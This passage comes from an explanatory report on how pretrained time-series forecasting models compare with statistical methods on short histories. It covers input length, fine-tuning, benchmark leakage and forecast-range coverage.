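Automatic ARIMA alone scored 1.175 with 24 months of history. With only two yearly cycles, the classical procedures tend to miss the seasonal pattern, which probably explains much of why they did worse. A pretrained model can apply a seasonal pattern after seeing it twice because many of its training series were seasonal. With the full histories, whose median length is 281 months, the leading methods were within 2% of one another.

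Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether the lead at 24 months is statistically significant. The developers may also have trained their models on these series, which had been public for years. The shop's 36 months fall between the two columns, so a pretrained model would probably beat a good statistical combination by a few per cent at most.

### How much accuracy a shorter input costs

Meyer and colleagues shortened the input of t0-alpha on 12 forecasting tasks, from 8,192 values down to 64. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the value that occurred, and where lower is better. With 64 values, the score was 42% worse on hourly data but only 3.7% worse on daily and less frequent data. Sixty-four hours is less than three days, too short to show a weekly pattern, while 64 days cover nine weeks.

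The 3.7% probably understates the loss of accuracy on slow data, because some of those series may not have been much longer than 64 values. The test also compares the model only with itself, and its shortest input is nearly twice as long as the shop's history. On daily COVID-19 deaths, the model scored 22% better with the last 64 values than with all 182, because the early months of the pandemic were a poor guide to the later ones.

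Which values remain can matter more than how many. When Meyer and colleagues blanked out three quarters of each input at random, the score on the COVID-19 data became 6.5 times as bad, even though about 45 values remained. TiRex and Chronos-2 also did several times worse. A shop with 36 consecutive months of data is better off than one with 36 values scattered over ten years.

*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) ran a larger test of input length. Cutting histories to 512 steps made a statistically significant difference for three of the four models in its main test. But the test provides little evidence about short series, because it included only data sets whose median series had at least 1,024 steps.

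### Six models on newly collected data

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) compared six pretrained models with ARIMA, a running average, a random walk with drift, and a small PatchTST network trained from scratch on the history before each forecast. Two of the series, vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction and hourly electricity load in Poland, were recent enough to lie outside the models' known training data. The third was the daily price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The table shows how symmetric percentage error changed with input length.

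| Series and horizon | Model | Short input | Error | Long input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish electricity, 24 hours | Chronos-2 | 120 | 6.70 | 624 | 4.4 |
| Vehicle counts, 60 seconds | TimesFM | 180 | 36 | 2,460 | 22.5 |
| Vehicle counts, 60 seconds | PatchTST | 180 | 31.5 | 2,460 | 52 |
| S&P 500 fund, 5 days | TiRex | 25 | 1.40 | 509 | 1.26 |

The pretrained models needed a fairly long history to do well on the seasonal electricity data. On the vehicle counts, TimesFM did worse than a PatchTST trained from scratch with the shortest input and much better with the longest. So the usual view that pretraining helps most when history is short does not hold here. Traffic lights give the per-second counts an irregular rhythm, and TimesFM may have needed several cycles to detect it.

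The statistical methods in this benchmark were weak. The ARIMA model had a fixed order, and there was no seasonal naive forecast. On the electricity data, the three best pretrained models had an error of about 4% at 12 hours ahead, against 14% for ARIMA and 13% for the running average. Without a seasonal naive forecast to compare against, this gap shows mainly that the daily cycle matters. The fund's price has no seasonal pattern, and one day ahead the random walk had an error of 0.79%, against 0.80% for TiRex and 0.82% for Chronos-2.

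### Daily returns with 64 or 256 past values

*Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts* (Bulut, 2026) had five pretrained models forecast the next day's return for 56 assets, using either the last 64 or the last 256 daily returns. The test covered 434 dates between January 2025 and September 2026. The table gives the mean absolute error in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

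| Forecaster | 256 returns | 64 returns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v3 | 155.1 | 158.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 155.3 | 159.8 |
| Moirai 2 | 156.1 | 159.7 |
| TimesFM 3 | 156.9 | 160.6 |
| Toto 2 | 156.2 | 158.0 |
| One-lag autoregression, fitted each time | 155.3 | 156.8 |
| Always zero | 154.8 | 154.8 |

The shorter input raised every pretrained model's error by 1.8 to 4.6 basis points, and none beat a forecast of zero at either length. Given 64 returns, all five were less accurate than the autoregression Bulut fitted to 65. The pretrained models' weights were the same at both lengths, so the extra error came from how they responded to a short stretch of noise.

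An ideal forecaster that accounted for how unpredictable returns are would have made forecasts close to zero. These models probably learned from training series with more structure, so they treat chance runs in a short history as patterns. Bulut chose the assets and designed the comparison after seeing the results for 256 returns, and the losses are only 1 to 3% of the error, but the direction was the same for all five models.

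A longer input can also make forecasts worse. In simulations, Bulut gave the pretrained models 256 daily returns in which the relationship between one day's return and the next reversed part-way through. In all 30 comparisons in the higher-signal setting, the older data made the models less likely to beat zero. An autoregression fitted to only the latest 65 returns recovered quickly, beating zero on more than 99% of simulated paths once all 65 came from after the reversal. After a sudden change in the market, a simple model fitted to the months since then can therefore be safer.

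### Fine-tuning on a small data set

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on the user's own data, which brings back the variance that zero-shot use avoids. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark. They either updated all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 512 by 512 weight matrix, LoRA with their settings learns 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144.

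The table gives a score for the forecast distribution relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Lower scores are better. Laglil and colleagues divided the data sets into thirds by their total number of observations.

| Data sets | Zero-shot | All weights | LoRA, all training data | LoRA, 20% of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 | 0.471 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.394 |
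| Large | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 | 0.330 |

On small data sets, updating all the weights raised the error by 36%, and LoRA raised it by 11 to 13%. On medium and large ones, LoRA lowered the error by 2 to 3% when it used all the training data. Every run had the same limit of 4,000 training steps, and fewer steps might have done less harm. Laglil and colleagues also updated all the weights of TTM-R3-PT, a much smaller pretrained model, and its results on small data sets barely changed (0.492 against 0.494).

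Even these small data sets usually have hundreds of observations or more. The shop has 36, and SynForecast's fine-tuning also raised the error on the shortest monthly histories. Using the pretrained model without fine-tuning is the better default for such a shop.

### Test data inside the training data

A pretrained model may have seen the test data during pretraining, because the test values of the M-competition, M3 and M4 have long been public and developers gather their training series from public archives. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that "zero-shot" means only that nobody updated the parameters on the target series. The term doesn't cover what data the developers used in pretraining, or whether the system retrieves similar series from a database when it forecasts, so they want both reported with every benchmark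 score.

Cutting a public series short makes the problem worse. In an M4 test with 24 months of input, a model that trained on the whole series may have learned from the months removed for the test. Its advantage over ETS would then come from a longer history, which a new product doesn't have. The model gets this advantage even if it trained only on the earlier part of each series, which benchmarks often allow.

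The organisers of fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, now require developers to declare any test data set that was in a model's training data. They replace the model's score on that data set with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Eight tasks were declared for t0-alpha, and the rule lowered its overall score from 42.9 to 42.2 (higher is better). The rule depends on honest and complete declarations. Meyer and colleagues kept every declared fev-bench data set out of the training data for their newer model, t0-beta.

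TIME, another benchmark, uses 50 new data sets from 2020 to 2025. If leakage explained much of the pretrained models' success, their lead should shrink there, but the evidence is mixed. The top model, TimesFM-3, had a CRPS of 0.456 relative to the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval and a worse 0.536 on TIME, while its relative MASE improved from 0.667 to 0.640. Differences between the data sets could explain either change.

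Networks trained only on simulated series have not seen the test series in training, so on this point the M-competition results of *The Simulacrum* are more trustworthy than the score of a large pretrained model, whose training data may have included those series.

### Forecast ranges on short histories

A shop ordering stock needs a range as well as a single forecast. Pretrained models usually produce quantiles, such as a level that sales should stay below nine times out of ten. Across all of GIFT-Eval, t0-alpha's ranges were only slightly too narrow. Its 80% range contained 78.4% of outcomes, and its 50% range contained 47.8%. Coverage was somewhat worse on data sets with few forecasts.

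The software released with t0-alpha returns the 90% quantile whenever a user asks for a higher one, so its extreme quantiles can be badly wrong. A shop that asks for enough stock to meet demand in 99 months out of 100 would get enough for about 89. Meyer and colleagues used a formula that needs no further training to estimate quantiles above 90%, and the coverage of the 99% quantile rose to 98.4%.

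In the six-model benchmark, forecast ranges were less reliable when the input was short. Michael and colleagues measured the gap between the share of values outside an 80% range and the intended 20%. For Chronos-2 on the Polish electricity data, the gap was 17 percentage points with 120 hours of input and 4 with 624. Long horizons reduced reliability more. On the vehicle counts, the gap for TimesFM rose from almost nothing at 10 seconds ahead to 73 points at 1,800 seconds, where nearly all the values lay outside the range. The gaps for TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed below 6 points on those counts.

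Ranges with good average coverage can also have poor coverage on a particular series. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a network on simulated autoregressions of 12 to 64 values. Its ranges had the right coverage across all the series but the wrong coverage for some coefficient values. To correct this, they simulated many series from each set of coefficients and added a penalty when coverage for that set was wrong. The shop can't check this from its own data. If its 80% range really covered only 60% of months, nine or more of 12 independent months would still fall inside it about 23% of the time.

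### How many benchmark series are short

Pretrained models lead the large public benchmarks, far ahead of traditional statistical methods. Meyer and colleagues compared zero-shot models in September 2026, and TimesFM-3 ranked first on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. Its average CRPS on GIFT-Eval was less than half that of the seasonal naive forecast.

Very little of that lead comes from short series. Of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, five average about 100 values or fewer per series, according to the data-set lengths listed by Laglil and colleagues. They are monthly car-part sales (51 values), weekly solar power (52), monthly hospital data (84) and two weekly series from electricity transformers (103 each). Car-part sales come closest to the shop's case, with 39 months of input after the 12 test months are removed. GIFT-Eval has just one quarterly and one yearly task. TIME breaks down its scores by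 features such as trend and seasonal strength, but not by length of history.

The GIFT-Eval score is a geometric mean over the 97 tasks, so five of them have little influence on it. If a model's error doubled on all five, its score would worsen by only 3.6%, less than the gap between the first- and third-placed models.
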